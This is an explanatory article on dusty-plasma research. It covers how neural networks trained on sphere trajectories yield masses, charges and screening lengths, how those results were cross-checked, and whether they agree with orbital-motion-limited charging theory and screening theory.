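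Because the pull rises steeply at short distances, the tug is strong and brief. A brief tug once per breath also contains a vibration at twice the breathing frequency, which is close to the natural frequency of the bobbing. Breathing then strengthens the bobbing, and bobbing strengthens the breathing. In a simplified model with two oscillators, Shu and colleagues found that the growth rate of the breathing is

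g = g₀ + C × A²

where A is the size of the breathing motion, C is a constant that depends on the wake force, and g₀ is the growth rate without feedback from the wakes. In their example, g₀ is 0.525 per second, so the breathing would double every 1.3 seconds. The second term makes it grow faster as it gets larger, which fits the sudden melting.

The main evidence for this feedback in the experiment is a second, weaker vibration in the cluster's height, at about half the main bobbing frequency. This second vibration matches the frequency at which the breathing would tug the cluster down. It appeared in the clusters of 2, 3 and 7 spheres.

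The researchers tested the explanation by simulating three spheres with and without wakes. They represented each wake as a positive cloud 0.135 millimeters below its sphere, with 30% or 40% of the sphere's charge, and added random vertical kicks. With wakes, the simulation produced sudden melting and the extra vibration. Without them, the cluster melted only if the kicks were strong enough to make it bob more than the real one did, and the extra vibration did not appear.

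Two of the simulations had similar average kinetic energies, 0.118 femtojoules with wakes and 0.102 without, although the one without wakes needed stronger kicks. Its energy fluctuated as it would in an ordinary warm gas, while the energy in the simulation with wakes stayed low for long periods and then rose in bursts, as in the experiment. The researchers separated the work done by the two parts of the force and found that the ordinary part alternately added and removed energy as the cluster expanded and contracted, while the non-reciprocal part kept adding it.

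In the 18-sphere cluster, by contrast, the inner spheres moved outward while the outer ones moved inward. Because the spheres did not all approach each other at once, the cluster got no regular tug. It still melted, but less violently and without the extra vibration. Burton's group had also seen repeated melting in crystals of hundreds of particles, where differences in particle size were enough to explain it. Non-reciprocal forces are therefore one cause of repeated melting, and they seem to matter most in small, symmetrical clusters.

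The explanation depends on vertical forces, which the neural networks in the PNAS study did not measure. Shu and colleagues chose the size and depth of the simulated wakes rather than deriving them from the measured curves, and they describe the match with the experiment as qualitative. They also left out the charge that a sphere can lose in another's wake, which had distorted the vertical forces measured by Lisin's group. A network trained on vertical motion could test the proposed pull directly, but the camera would have to record more volumes during each vertical oscillation.

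## Extracting mass, charge and screening length, and checking them

The pair network's curves show how strongly one sphere accelerates another at each distance. To obtain mass, charge and screening length, Yu and colleagues fitted the screened Coulomb formula to the finished curves.

### One fit for all the pairs

The researchers used the curves for spheres at the same height, where they expected the two forces in each pair to be equal and opposite. Dividing the screened Coulomb force by the mass of sphere *i* gives the reduced force on it:

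fᵢⱼ = (Kᵢⱼ/ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λᵢⱼ) × e^(−ρ/λᵢⱼ), with Kᵢⱼ = qᵢqⱼ / (4πε₀mᵢ)

Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the push that sphere *j* gives sphere *i*, and λᵢⱼ is the screening length for the pair.

The researchers chose a height of 0.03 millimeters, on the same scale as the spheres' average heights, and separations from 0.3 to 1.2 millimeters in steps of about 0.01 millimeters. For 15 spheres, this gives 210 curves with about 19,000 values in total. They then adjusted the masses, charges and screening lengths of all the spheres together in a single least-squares fit. They repeated the fit for each of the ten trained models and averaged the results.

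One screening length for the whole plasma did not fit the curves well. Giving each pair its own would have added 105 unknowns, so the researchers gave each of the 15 spheres a value λᵢ and used √(λᵢλⱼ) for each pair. They say this shortcut has no basis in physical theory.

The fit minimizes the unweighted squared errors in the reduced force, so errors at short distances count most. With a screening length of 0.45 millimeters, the force at 0.3 millimeters is about 54 times the force at 1.2 millimeters, and a 10% error at the shorter distance counts nearly 3,000 times as much as a 10% error at the longer one. The close-range part of a curve mostly determines the charges. Screening has its largest effect farther out, where the same relative error has less influence on the fit.

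Even the best fit differs visibly and systematically from the learned curves. Yu and colleagues expected this because the formula omits the wakes. They treat the formula as a good approximation for spheres at equal heights and warn that the fitted charges and screening lengths need careful interpretation.

### What the curves determine

The two curves for a pair give the ratio of the masses. If spheres 1 and 3 push each other equally hard, their charges cancel when one strength is divided by the other:

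K₁₃ / K₃₁ = m₃ / m₁

For the light and heavy spheres in the group's example, this ratio is 2.6.

Going by the manufacturer's labels, a 12.8-micrometer sphere should have roughly 2.5 times the mass of a 9.46-micrometer one and 4.1 times the mass of an 8-micrometer one. The measured ratio is closer to 2.5. But the paper labels a cluster of five similar spheres in this recording as 8 micrometers across. If the light sphere belongs to that cluster, the heavy one would be about 11 micrometers across, which matches none of the manufacturer's labels.

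Finding the charges takes a third sphere, because one pair gives only the product of two charges. With three spheres, the strengths can be combined so that the charges of spheres 2 and 3 cancel:

K₁₃ × K₂₁ / K₂₃ = q₁² / (4πε₀m₁)

This gives the square of a sphere's charge, divided by its mass, and the same calculation works for every other sphere. The curves don't determine the charge and mass separately. For example, a result of 58 cubic millimeters per second squared would fit either a sphere of 0.40 nanograms carrying about 10,000 electron charges or a sphere of 1.60 nanograms carrying about 20,000.

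Fifteen spheres give 210 strengths, which the fit must match with only 29 independent numbers (15 masses and 15 charges, minus one common scale). For example, the mass ratio of spheres 1 and 3 must equal the ratio of 1 and 2 multiplied by the ratio of 2 and 3. If the forces between level spheres of different sizes were unequal in some irregular way, no set of masses would satisfy all these conditions. But this check could miss a regular inequality. If every force were stronger by a factor that depended only on the size of the sphere it acted on, the ratios would still agree with each other, but the masses would be wrong.

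### Setting the scale

The remaining ambiguity affects all the spheres at once. If every mass is divided by four and every charge by two, each force also falls to a quarter, so the accelerations and the fit stay the same. Because the strength of the trap is also unknown, no recording of horizontal motion could resolve this, however long or precise.

Yu and colleagues removed it by requiring the spheres in the heaviest group, labeled 12.8 micrometers, to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the manufacturer's figure. The label allows a variation of 0.32 micrometers in diameter, which corresponds to 0.12 nanograms, or about 7% of the mass. If the group's true average differed from the label by that much, every mass would be off by about 7% and every charge by about 3.5%.

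The charge exponent, which is the power *p* in the rule that charge grows as mass to the power *p*, would not change. It depends on how the charges of light and heavy spheres compare, so multiplying all the masses by one factor and all the charges by another does not affect it.

### Weighing a sphere by its drag

The drag network offers another way to find the masses, without using the forces between spheres. Gas atoms strike a moving sphere more often from the front than from behind. In a gas this thin, the resulting drag is proportional to the sphere's cross-section, and therefore to the square of its diameter. Its mass grows as the cube of the diameter, so the drag per unit of mass is inversely proportional to the diameter. For plastic spheres in argon, Epstein's law, which dates from 1924, gives

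γ = 12.2 × P / d

with the drag coefficient γ per second, the pressure P in pascals and the diameter d in micrometers.

For a 12.8-micrometer sphere at 1 pascal, γ is 12.2 / 12.8, or 0.95 per second. To find a particle's mass, the researchers take γ from the network, use the law to calculate the diameter, and multiply the volume of a sphere that size by the density of the plastic, 1,510 kilograms per cubic meter.

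Because mass depends on the cube of the diameter, a small percentage error in the drag roughly triples in the calculated mass. The table shows the effect of a 5% error at 1 pascal.

| Labeled diameter (µm) | Drag coefficient (per second) | Labeled mass (ng) | Mass if drag is 5% too high (ng) | Mass if drag is 5% too low (ng) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 1.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 9.46 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
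| 12.8 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.92 |

An error in the pressure reading would affect the calculated masses of all the spheres in the same way, as would an error in the constant 12.2, which depends partly on how argon atoms rebound from the plastic. If the atoms bounced off like balls from a smooth wall, the constant would be about 8.5, and the calculated masses would be a third as large.

Drag is also hard to measure in this experiment because it is weak. A 12.8-micrometer sphere circling 3 millimeters from the center twice a second moves at 38 millimeters per second. At that speed, drag slows it by 36 millimeters per second squared, compared with a total acceleration of 474 millimeters per second squared. A 5% error in drag is less than 2 millimeters per second squared, which is smaller than the tracking error in a single averaged acceleration. The network can measure something that small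 only by combining thousands of windows.

For the same reason, the accuracy score barely tests the drag term. Drag accounts for about 0.6% of the squared acceleration in this example, so a model without drag could still score about 0.994, within the range of scores from the group's five experiments. The evidence that the drag term is right therefore has to come from the masses.

### Comparing the two masses

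Yu and colleagues report excellent agreement between the two mass estimates across all five recordings, which contain 65 spheres. In the thesis, Yu relies on this comparison to show that a model can learn the physics of an experiment whose true forces nobody knows. Yu considers a good forecast weaker evidence, because a model can predict motion well for the wrong reasons. Yu gives the example of the ancient system of epicycles, which predicted the positions of the planets while wrongly placing the Earth at the center.

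The agreement between the two mass estimates rules out several errors. If the environment network had absorbed part of the drag, the masses from drag would be wrong, but those from the pair forces would not. The comparison also helps check whether spheres of different sizes at the same height push each other equally. If they do, the pair forces give the correct mass ratio. When that ratio is 2.6, the heavier sphere is 1.38 times as wide, and the lighter one should have 1.38 times the drag coefficient. Unequal pushes would give a false mass ratio that did not match the drag.

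The two mass estimates agree partly because of the manufacturer's figure. The researchers used it to set the heaviest group's average mass to 1.65 nanograms in the pair-force estimate. They did not set the average in the drag estimate, so a match there supports the drag law and the pressure reading. The lighter spheres provide a stronger test because both estimates of their masses come from the model.

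The two methods are not fully independent. The networks were trained together on the same trajectories, and both use a sphere's average height as its size identifier. Within a recording, each method therefore produces a smooth curve of mass against average height, and the comparison tests whether the two curves coincide. This provides much less information than 65 separate weighings would. If one sphere had an unusual mass for its height, both methods would probably assign it the mass typical of spheres at similar heights, and their results would still agree.

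The check is also weaker for charge than for mass, because the masses come from the ratio between two pushes. In the 2024 version of the preprint, Yu and colleagues argue that the agreement suggests the strength of the pair force is right, and therefore the charge too. But if the network underestimated both pushes in every pair by 20%, the masses would be unchanged and the charges would be about 11% too low. An error that grew with the size of the two spheres could even change the charge exponent without changing the masses, provided it affected both pushes in a pair equally.

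### A plasma with known answers

The researchers could test the charges directly only in a simulation. They simulated 15 spheres with an average diameter of 10 micrometers and a standard deviation of 1 micrometer. A slightly asymmetric trap held the spheres together, a swirling force drove them around, and random kicks kept them moving up and down. Each sphere's charge was proportional to its diameter at any given height and increased with depth. To represent the wake, the researchers placed a cloud of positive charge below each sphere, with half the magnitude of the sphere's own charge. The screening length was 0.80 millimeters for every pair.

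The physicists chose the settings partly from measured vibration frequencies and partly by eye, so that the motion resembled that in the real recordings. Then they added 5-micrometer errors to the positions, trained the networks and ran the same fit.

| Quantity | Value in the simulation | Value from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Charge exponent | 1/3 | 0.31 |
| Strength K for one light pair (mm³/s²) | 103 | 89 |
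| Charges | Set by the researchers | 5% to 10% too low |
| Screening length (mm) | 0.80 for all pairs | 0.48 to 0.52 |

In the simulation, the inferred pair forces were within 10% of the true ones and both sets of masses were close to the true masses, but the charges were too low. Comparing the masses cannot detect this kind of error.

The error in the charge exponent is small. For a fourfold difference in mass, an exponent of 1/3 gives a charge ratio of 1.59, and 0.31 gives 1.54. An error that scales all the charges by the same factor does not affect the exponent, so the fit could get the exponent nearly right even though every charge was too low.

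The screening length is much less accurate, mainly because of the wakes. When two spheres at the same height are close together, each sphere's wake is noticeably farther from the other sphere than the sphere itself is, and it pulls partly downward, so it cancels less of the horizontal push. At larger separations, the two distances are almost equal and the wake cancels more of the push. The force therefore falls off faster with distance than it would from screening alone, and the formula can match this only with a shorter screening length.

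If the screening length is 0.80 millimeters and a wake with 45% of the sphere's charge sits 0.2 millimeters below it, the wake cancels 25% of the horizontal push at a distance of 0.3 millimeters and 43% at 1.2 millimeters. A screened Coulomb curve that matches the net force at both distances has a screening length of 0.61 millimeters and gives charges about 12% too low. Both errors are in the same direction as in the group's simulation.

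The fitted screening lengths in the simulation differed by about 8% between pairs, although the true value was the same for all. The method can therefore create a small false dependence on size, but in the real plasma the lengths differed by almost a factor of three.

The simulation shares many of the model's assumptions, such as wakes that extend straight down and charges that respond instantly to a change in height. A good result therefore shows that the networks and the fit can recover forces of this kind from noisy positions, but not how well they would work if the real plasma broke one of the assumptions, for example if a sphere lost charge in its neighbor's wake.

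### Comparing light and heavy spheres at one height

The fit compares the charges of all the spheres at one height, 0.03 millimeters, although heavy spheres normally float lower than light ones. That height is about midway between the average heights of the lightest and heaviest spheres for which the paper gives averages, so it is near the edge of both spheres' height ranges.

The last column gives a rough estimate of how often the spheres reached this height, based on the published figures for the 15-sphere recording. A typical sphere deviated from its average height by 0.12 millimeters. The estimate assumes that this figure applies to every sphere and that each sphere's heights followed a bell curve.

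| Sphere | Average height (mm) | Distance from 0.03 mm, in standard deviations | Share of time at or beyond 0.03 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.234 | 1.7 | 4% to 5% |
| Intermediate | −0.053 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Heavy | −0.150 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Heaviest | −0.161 | 1.6 | 6% |

The bell curve may overestimate this share of time. If a sphere bobbed steadily by the same amount, a standard deviation of 0.12 millimeters would correspond to swings of 0.17 millimeters either way. The light sphere would then never sink below 0.06 millimeters, and the heavy ones would never rise above 0.02 millimeters. The true share depends on how much the size of the swings varied.

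Level encounters between a light and a heavy sphere are even rarer. By the bell-curve estimate, the light sphere is level with the heavy one or below it about 1% of the time. The two would also have to be within 1.2 millimeters of each other horizontally, which leaves roughly half a dozen of the recording's 9,880 volumes for each such pair. The network has to extrapolate to level spheres from other pairs and from encounters in which the light sphere is higher and the wakes make the forces unequal.

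In the thesis, Yu repeats the fit at other heights with a stricter rule that includes a sphere only if the height lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of that sphere's own motion. If the bell-curve estimate is right, the heavy spheres would narrowly pass this test at 0.03 millimeters and the light ones would narrowly fail. Yu estimates that including different spheres at different heights may shift the charges by less than 5%.

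The network might not fully separate the effect of height on charge from the effect of size. Charge increases with depth, so a heavy sphere has more charge than a light one partly because it floats lower. If the network learned too weak a dependence on height, the fit at 0.03 millimeters would give the heavy spheres too much charge and the light ones too little, and the charge exponent would be too high. For spheres with a fourfold difference in mass, wrongly attributing a 10% difference in charge to size would raise the exponent by about 0.07.

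The simulation is somewhat reassuring. With its settings, the researchers' example light and heavy spheres would float at heights about 0.32 millimeters apart, close to the 0.4 millimeters in the real recording. The difference in height alone would give the heavy sphere 37% more charge. If the network had attributed all of this extra charge to size, the exponent would have been about 0.6, but it was 0.31.

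How far this result applies to the experiment depends on whether the simulated spheres moved up and down as much as the real ones. The simulated spheres also varied continuously in size around 10 micrometers, whereas the experimenters mixed batches of distinct sizes, leaving gaps that the network has to interpolate across. The group published both sets of trajectories, so other researchers could compare the vertical motion and repeat the test with matching sizes.

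### A check from the vertical motion

Yu's thesis contains another check, which uses the spheres' vertical motion. The training ignored vertical acceleration, so this information is largely new. At a sphere's resting height, the electric field pushes it up as hard as gravity pulls it down, and the frequency of its bobbing shows how quickly the upward push changes with height:

- m × g = q × E
- m × ω² = −(slope of q × E with height)

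Here E is the upward push per unit of charge, g is the acceleration of gravity, and ω is 2π times the bobbing frequency. For a sphere bobbing 25 times per second, the push weakens by about 25% when the sphere rises by 0.1 millimeters. Part of the decrease comes from the field and part from the sphere's charge, which falls with height until it levels off at about 0.26 millimeters. Yu takes that height as the top of the sheath.

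Yu used the masses from the fit and the charges at several heights to solve the two equations for each sphere, which gave the field and its slope at the sphere's resting height. Spheres of different masses rest at different heights, so their field values together trace how the field changes through the sheath. Yu found that the slopes calculated for individual spheres fit this curve, although the calculation did not require them to.

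This agreement helps test whether the network confused the effects of height and size. If it had underestimated how quickly a sphere's charge falls with height, the equations would attribute too much of the decrease in electric force to the field, and the calculated slopes would be too steep for the curve. The comparison cannot reveal an error shared by all the charges, because halving every charge would double both the field and its slope. It also assumes that gravity and the electric field are the only important vertical forces, ignoring the downward push of the streaming ions.

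Yu made this comparison for the 15-sphere recording, in which the spheres moved up and down the most. In the 18-sphere recording, a typical sphere deviated from its average height by only 0.033 millimeters. A sphere whose average height was 0.1 millimeters from the height chosen for the fit would reach that chosen height only about 0.1% of the time.

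## Testing the theory that charge grows in proportion to radius

Yu and colleagues used the mass and charge they had found for each sphere to test orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, the standard theory of how particles charge in a plasma. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that charge is proportional to radius. The measured charges came close to this rule at the lowest pressure in the study, but grew much faster with radius at the highest.

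### From two currents to a charge

A sphere stops charging when electrons and ions arrive at the same rate. Douglass, Land and colleagues (2011), in *Dust particle charge in plasma with ion flow and electron depletion*, write out both rates for a sphere above an electrode. When the ions stream much faster than their random thermal motion, the rates for a sphere of radius a are

- electrons per second = a² × √(8π) × nₑ × vₑ × e^(−V/Tₑ)
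- ions per second = a² × π × nᵢ × u × (1 + 2eV / mᵢu²)

Here nₑ and nᵢ are the numbers of electrons and ions per cubic meter, vₑ is the electrons' thermal speed, and u is the ions' streaming speed. V is the size of the sphere's negative voltage, and Tₑ is the electron temperature in electronvolts. In the bracket, e is an electron's charge and mᵢ is an ion's mass.

The exponential gives the share of electrons with enough energy to reach the sphere despite its repulsion. The bracket describes how the sphere's attraction widens its target area for ions, since some that would have missed curve inward and hit it. OML theory is named for the widest orbit that still ends on the surface, which it finds using conservation of energy and angular momentum.

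Both rates contain a factor of a², so the radius cancels when they are equal, and the floating voltage doesn't depend on the sphere's size. For argon ions entering the sheath at their usual speed, with equal numbers of electrons and ions, it is about 3.9 × Tₑ, or 4 to 8 volts in the Emory plasma. At that voltage, electrons strike the sphere at only about 2% of the rate they would if it were uncharged, while the sphere collects ions from an area almost nine times its own cross-section.

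A small sphere stores charge like a capacitor:

q = 2πε₀ × d × V

where d is its diameter. (The PNAS paper prints this formula with q and V exchanged, but the group's simulation uses the correct form.) Each volt puts about 2,800 electrons on an 8-micrometer sphere and 4,400 on a 12.8-micrometer one. If both have the same voltage, the larger sphere has 1.6 times the charge because it is 1.6 times as wide. Mass grows as the cube of the diameter, so charge grows as the cube root of mass, which gives a charge exponent of 1/3.

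### Which assumptions could change the exponent

According to Yu and colleagues, this prediction assumes that the temperatures and densities of the electrons and ions are known and uniform, and that collisions can be ignored.

The capacitor formula also requires the sphere to be much smaller than the plasma's screening length. *Orbital-motion-limited theory of dust charging and plasma response* (2015) confirms that the usual relation between charge and voltage works well in that case. For the largest Emory spheres, the correction is at most about 3%, too small to change the exponent noticeably.

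The theory works well when its assumptions hold. *Comparison of dust charging between Orbital-Motion-Limited theory and Particle-In-Cell simulations* (2016) tested a revised version against simulations of a hydrogen plasma with equally hot electrons and ions. The predicted charge was within 20% of the simulated charge, even for particles with a radius ten times the screening length.

The a² cancels whatever the density, temperature or ion speed. Hotter electrons, for example, would raise the voltage of every sphere at a given height by the same factor, and the exponent would still be 1/3. Nemenman told Emory News that the growth of charge with size "depends on the density and temperature of the plasma". Within OML theory, however, those quantities alone cannot change the exponent. That would require something that affects large and small spheres differently, such as a difference in height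 or collisions near the sphere.

### The measured exponents

The group fitted a charge exponent *p* to the charges and masses in each of the five recordings. The exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with gas pressure. The table shows what these values imply for spheres of 0.40 and 1.65 nanograms, the labeled masses of the smallest and largest sizes.

| Charge exponent | Charge grows as diameter to the power | Charge of heavy sphere ÷ light sphere | Voltage of heavy sphere ÷ light sphere |
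|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (lowest measured) | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 1/3 (simplest theory) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 (highest measured) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

With an exponent of 0.80, charge grows even faster than surface area, which would give an exponent of 2/3. If the light sphere had 10,000 electrons, the heavy one would have about 31,000 and almost twice the voltage, although both were in the same plasma at the same height.

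The exponent rose with pressure throughout, so the value of 0.30 comes from the 15-sphere run at 0.75 pascals and the value of 0.80 from the 18-sphere run at 1.20 pascals. The 0.30 is almost identical to the 0.31 that the same procedure gave for a simulated plasma with a true exponent of 1/3. The 15-sphere run, which has the best information about height, is therefore consistent with OML theory, and the evidence against the theory comes from the runs at higher pressures.

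Yu and colleagues cite the simulation and the agreement between the two mass estimates as evidence that the deviations "are likely real". The simulation shows that the method does not always exaggerate the exponent. The agreement between the mass estimates is less relevant, because an error in charge that grew with particle size could leave both estimates unchanged.

The physicists also considered whether ion wakes could distort the charges, and they argue that this effect becomes negligible when spheres are very close. But their fit starts at 0.3 millimeters, where the wake in the simple model still cancels about a quarter of the repulsion. If light spheres lost a quarter of their repulsion and heavy ones lost none, the exponent would rise by only about 0.1, so wakes alone are unlikely to raise it from 1/3 to 0.80.

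### Pressure or vertical motion

The spheres' vertical motion is a more serious concern. In the PNAS paper's table of runs, the run with the highest pressure had the least vertical motion, 0.033 millimeters, and the run with the lowest pressure had the most, 0.12 millimeters. Yu and colleagues do not raise this point.

With so little vertical motion, the network is more likely to misattribute the effect of height on charge to size. That error would raise the exponent most in the run where the group found the highest value.

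If the network attributed the effect of height to size, its exponent could be much too high. In the 15-sphere run, a light sphere's charge grew by about 40% over the 0.2 millimeters of the sheath where it changed fastest, and some light and heavy spheres floated at heights 0.4 millimeters apart. If charge grew this fast over the whole 0.4 millimeters and the network attributed all the growth to size, a true exponent of 1/3 would appear as 0.8. This is an extreme case, and the measured exponent of 0.30 suggests that the network did separate height from size in that run. But it had much less vertical motion to learn from in the 18-sphere run.

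Two of the three runs at 1.00 pascal are evidence against this explanation. The spheres' vertical motion was 0.060 millimeters in the 9-sphere run and 0.10 millimeters in the 10-sphere run, but the exponents were the same. If a lack of vertical motion strongly inflated the exponent, the 9-sphere run should have had the higher value, unless differences in the spheres or the plasma happened to compensate.

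The runs also used different mixes of spheres, with a cluster of five 8-micrometer spheres in the 0.75-pascal run and a cluster of five 9.46-micrometer spheres in the 1.20-pascal run. A 12.8-micrometer sphere has only 2.5 times the mass of a 9.46-micrometer one, so a 10% error in their charge ratio changes the exponent by 0.10. The same error changes the exponent by 0.07 when 12.8-micrometer spheres are compared with 8-micrometer ones.

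Even if pressure causes the trend, the exponent cannot keep rising at the same rate. Extending a straight line through the exponents at the lowest and highest pressures gives almost zero at 0.5 pascals and more than 1 at 1.4. With an exponent above 1, heavier spheres would float above lighter ones. The group says its experiments used pressures of 0.5 to 1.5 pascals, so it could look for these effects in the same chamber.

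Other researchers could check the exponent more simply, without the neural networks, by comparing the spheres' resting heights in the published trajectories. If the exponent is 1/3, a 1.65-nanogram sphere has to sink from the resting height of a 0.40-nanogram one until the upward push on it has grown 2.6-fold, whereas an exponent of 0.80 requires the push to grow by only a third. So if the exponent was 0.80 at 1.20 pascals, spheres of different sizes should have floated much closer together in height than at 0.75 pascals, provided the sheath's electric field was similar.

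A new experiment could put the same set of spheres through a series of rising and falling pressures while shaking them vertically. If pressure is the cause, the exponent should change with it.

### Earlier measurements at different heights

Experimenters had found charges that grew faster than radius before the Emory study. In *Comparison of non-invasive diagnostics for particle charge and screening length* (2010), Carstensen, Greiner and Piel measured pairs of plastic spheres in argon at 4 pascals. They rotated an electrode to set the gas spinning, which carried each pair around and pushed the two spheres apart. They calculated from the change in distance that a sphere 12 micrometers across held a charge of 19,500 electrons and one 20 micrometers across held 60,300.

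Carstensen and colleagues found a charge ratio of 3.1 for spheres with a diameter ratio of 1.67, which gives a charge exponent of 0.74, with an uncertainty of about 0.11 based on their error bars. Their second method, which used the spheres' natural vibrations, gives 0.67 with a larger uncertainty. They noted that this contradicted standard OML theory, that other experiments had found similar behavior, and that the cause was "not fully understood".

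In these experiments, each sphere stayed at its own resting height, so the larger ones were deeper in the sheath. Douglass and colleagues showed how this could make charge rise more steeply with radius, even if every sphere at a given height had the same voltage. In their model, ions speed up as they approach the electrode. Faster ions are harder for a sphere to capture, so the sphere becomes more negative. Closer to the electrode, electrons become scarce and the sphere becomes less negative. A sphere's charge is therefore greatest at an intermediate height.

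This also resolved an apparent contradiction between experiments. Carstensen's group had concluded that charge increases toward the electrode. Another group had put a plasma chamber on a centrifuge, which pushed the spheres lower by adding weight, and found that their charge decreased. Douglass and colleagues concluded that the groups had studied opposite sides of the maximum. The Emory spheres gain charge as they sink, so they are probably above the maximum.

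The model explains the direction of Carstensen's result better than its magnitude. For spheres of 12 and 20 micrometers, it gives charge ratios of 1.81 to 1.86, or an exponent of about 0.4. It also predicts more than 53,000 electrons on the smaller sphere, nearly three times the measured number. Douglass and colleagues had to run the model at 20 pascals because it does not work at 4, and the higher pressure may account for part of the difference.

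Height can change a sphere's charge more than size does. *The origin of large amplitude oscillations of dust particles* (2019), an earlier study from Burton's laboratory, estimated that a sphere had about 10,000 electrons at the edge of the sheath and 60,000 to 70,000 in the middle. At the resting height, it estimated 35,000, which agreed well with OML predictions for particles about 10 micrometers across. This comparison did not test how charge depends on size because it covered only one size at one height.

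The Emory group's contribution was to compare the spheres at a common height. If that comparison is accurate, Douglass's explanation cannot account for the high exponents, because the surrounding plasma is the same for every sphere. But if the network failed to separate height from size, the group may have measured the same effect that Carstensen's group did. The two highest exponents, 0.80 and 0.74, are similar enough to make this plausible, but the pressures and sphere sizes were too different for the similarity to prove it.

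### What collisions would do

Yu and colleagues consider the natural explanation for the trend with pressure to be collisions between ions and gas atoms, which become more frequent as pressure rises. But they argue that collisions should reduce the charge of larger spheres more, which would push the exponent in the wrong direction, below 1/3, so they leave the cause open.

*Ionization enhanced ion collection by a small floating grain in plasmas* (2011) describes how collisions reduce a sphere's charge. A fast ion passing the sphere can take an electron from a gas atom. The fast ion becomes neutral and flies on, while the atom becomes a slow ion. If this happens within a distance R₀ of the sphere, the slow ion cannot escape the sphere's attraction and eventually lands on it. The extra ions make the sphere less negative.

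The number of these collisions grows with the volume around the sphere, R₀³, while the ordinary ion current grows with a². When screening is weak, R₀ is proportional to the sphere's radius, so the extra ions matter more for a larger sphere. This gives the low exponent that Yu and colleagues expect. Once R₀ reaches the screening length, it grows much more slowly with the sphere's size, so the extra ions matter less for a larger sphere and the exponent can rise above 1/3.

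In *On the charge of dust particles in a low-pressure gas discharge plasma*, Zobnin and colleagues (2000) had already simulated how such collisions affect micrometer-sized particles. Their results suggested that the voltage could rise or fall with both pressure and particle size. The effect began to matter even when an ion traveled much farther than the screening length between collisions.

In an experiment a year later, charge did grow faster than radius. Fortov, Nefedov and colleagues (2001), in *Dependence of the Dust-Particle Charge on Its Size in a Glow-Discharge Plasma*, used plastic spheres 1.87, 4.82 and 13.57 micrometers across in neon. They pushed one sphere out of a cloud with a laser and filmed its return. At its highest speed, the electric force pulling it back equaled the drag from the gas, so they could calculate its charge. At 1 torr (133 pascals), the smallest sphere carried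 a charge of about 3,000 electrons and the largest about 110,000.

Fortov and colleagues' results correspond to charge exponents of 0.62 at 67 pascals and 0.56 at 200. Both exponents are well above 1/3, as in the Emory runs at higher pressure, but the exponent fell slightly as the pressure tripled. Fortov and colleagues suggested that collisions near the spheres were responsible. They also warned that plasma conditions probably varied along the cloud, so differences in position may have affected their result.

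According to the theory that Fortov and colleagues cite, a sphere's voltage increases with its size when its radius divided by the screening length is larger than the ion temperature divided by the electron temperature. In the Emory plasma, the temperature ratio is 0.02 to 0.04. For the largest spheres and a screening length of 1 to 2 millimeters, the ratio of radius to screening length is only 0.003 to 0.006, which supports the expectation of a low exponent. The ions in the sheath are probably too fast to do most of the screening. If they were slow enough, the screening length would be 0.2 to 0.3 millimeters, and the largest spheres would be close to the threshold.

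The threshold may not apply to the sheath. Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that versions of OML theory that include collisions usually ignore ion streaming, and their experiments involved both. *Charge measurement of SiO2 nanoparticles in an RF-plasma by IR absorption* (2021) found that silica nanoparticles in argon had about 200 more electrons at 4 pascals than at 30. This fits the idea that collisions reduce charge, but the measurements covered only one particle size, so they do not show whether large particles lose a greater share of their charge than small ones.

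### Work since the study

Two papers from early 2026 cite the Emory study, but neither tests its result on how charge varies with particle size. Howe and colleagues simulated two identical particles, and Shu and colleagues used spheres of nearly the same size.

Researchers still use the capacitor formula. *Investigating the growth cycles of titania and carbonaceous nano dusty plasmas* (2025), a dissertation on much smaller particles, combines it with a calculated voltage that depends strongly on how densely the particles are packed. For a particle with a radius of 300 nanometers, the voltage changes from about −7 volts to −0.5 volts as the number of particles per cubic meter rises from a billion to 10 trillion, because the dust then holds so many of the available electrons.

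Competition between particles for electrons is unlikely to explain the Emory exponents. Fifteen spheres with 10,000 electrons each hold 150,000 in total, while the region they move through contains 2 to 6 million free electrons. Any shortage of electrons would also lower the voltage of large and small spheres at the same height equally, so their charge would still be proportional to their radius.

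## Testing the assumption that screening length is the same for all particles

The fit that gave the spheres' charges also gave a screening length for each pair. Yu and colleagues found that this length increased with the size of the spheres. In the textbook picture, the screening length depends only on the plasma, so it should be the same for all pairs at the same height.

### The length that theory predicts

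Electrons screen a sphere over a distance that depends only on their temperature and density:

λₑ = 2.35 millimeters × √(Tₑ / nₑ)

Here Tₑ is in electronvolts and nₑ is in units of 10¹³ electrons per cubic meter. The screening length increases with electron temperature, because hotter electrons are harder for a sphere to push away, and decreases with density, because a denser plasma has more charge to rearrange. The sphere's size and charge do not appear in the formula.

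If the Emory plasma had as many electrons as ions, the measured temperatures and densities give these lengths:

| Electron temperature | 2 × 10¹³ per cubic meter | 6 × 10¹³ per cubic meter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 electronvolt | 1.7 mm | 1.0 mm |
| 2 electronvolts | 2.4 mm | 1.4 mm |

The group uses a range of 1 to 2 millimeters.

Slow ions would reduce the screening length to between 0.2 and 0.3 millimeters, but the ions in the sheath move too fast to screen this well. A fast ion passes a sphere before its path bends much, so fewer ions gather around the sphere.

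*Structure and Dynamics of Dust Clusters* (Carstensen, 2013) gives a formula for the screening length of ions that all stream at the same speed. The formula replaces the ions' thermal energy with twice their streaming energy. At the speed at which ions normally enter the sheath, their screening length is then about equal to the electrons'. The combined screening length of electrons and ions would then be about 0.7 times the electron length, or 0.7 to 1.7 millimeters. The ions contribute less to the screening as they speed up deeper in the sheath.

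Yu and colleagues leave the ions out as a first approximation. According to Carstensen, physicists still disagree about whether electrons or ions do most of the screening in the sheath.

### What the fits gave

At a height of 0.03 millimeters, the fitted screening length varied by almost a factor of three between pairs of particles. In separate fits at a height of 0.15 millimeters, it was 0.42 millimeters for two light spheres and 0.48 millimeters for a light sphere and an intermediate one. Both values are well below the 1 to 2 millimeters expected from screening by electrons.

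If the light pair's screening length is similar at the two heights, the heaviest pair's would be up to about 1.2 millimeters, which is within the expected range. The light spheres' screening length would then be the one that disagrees with theory.

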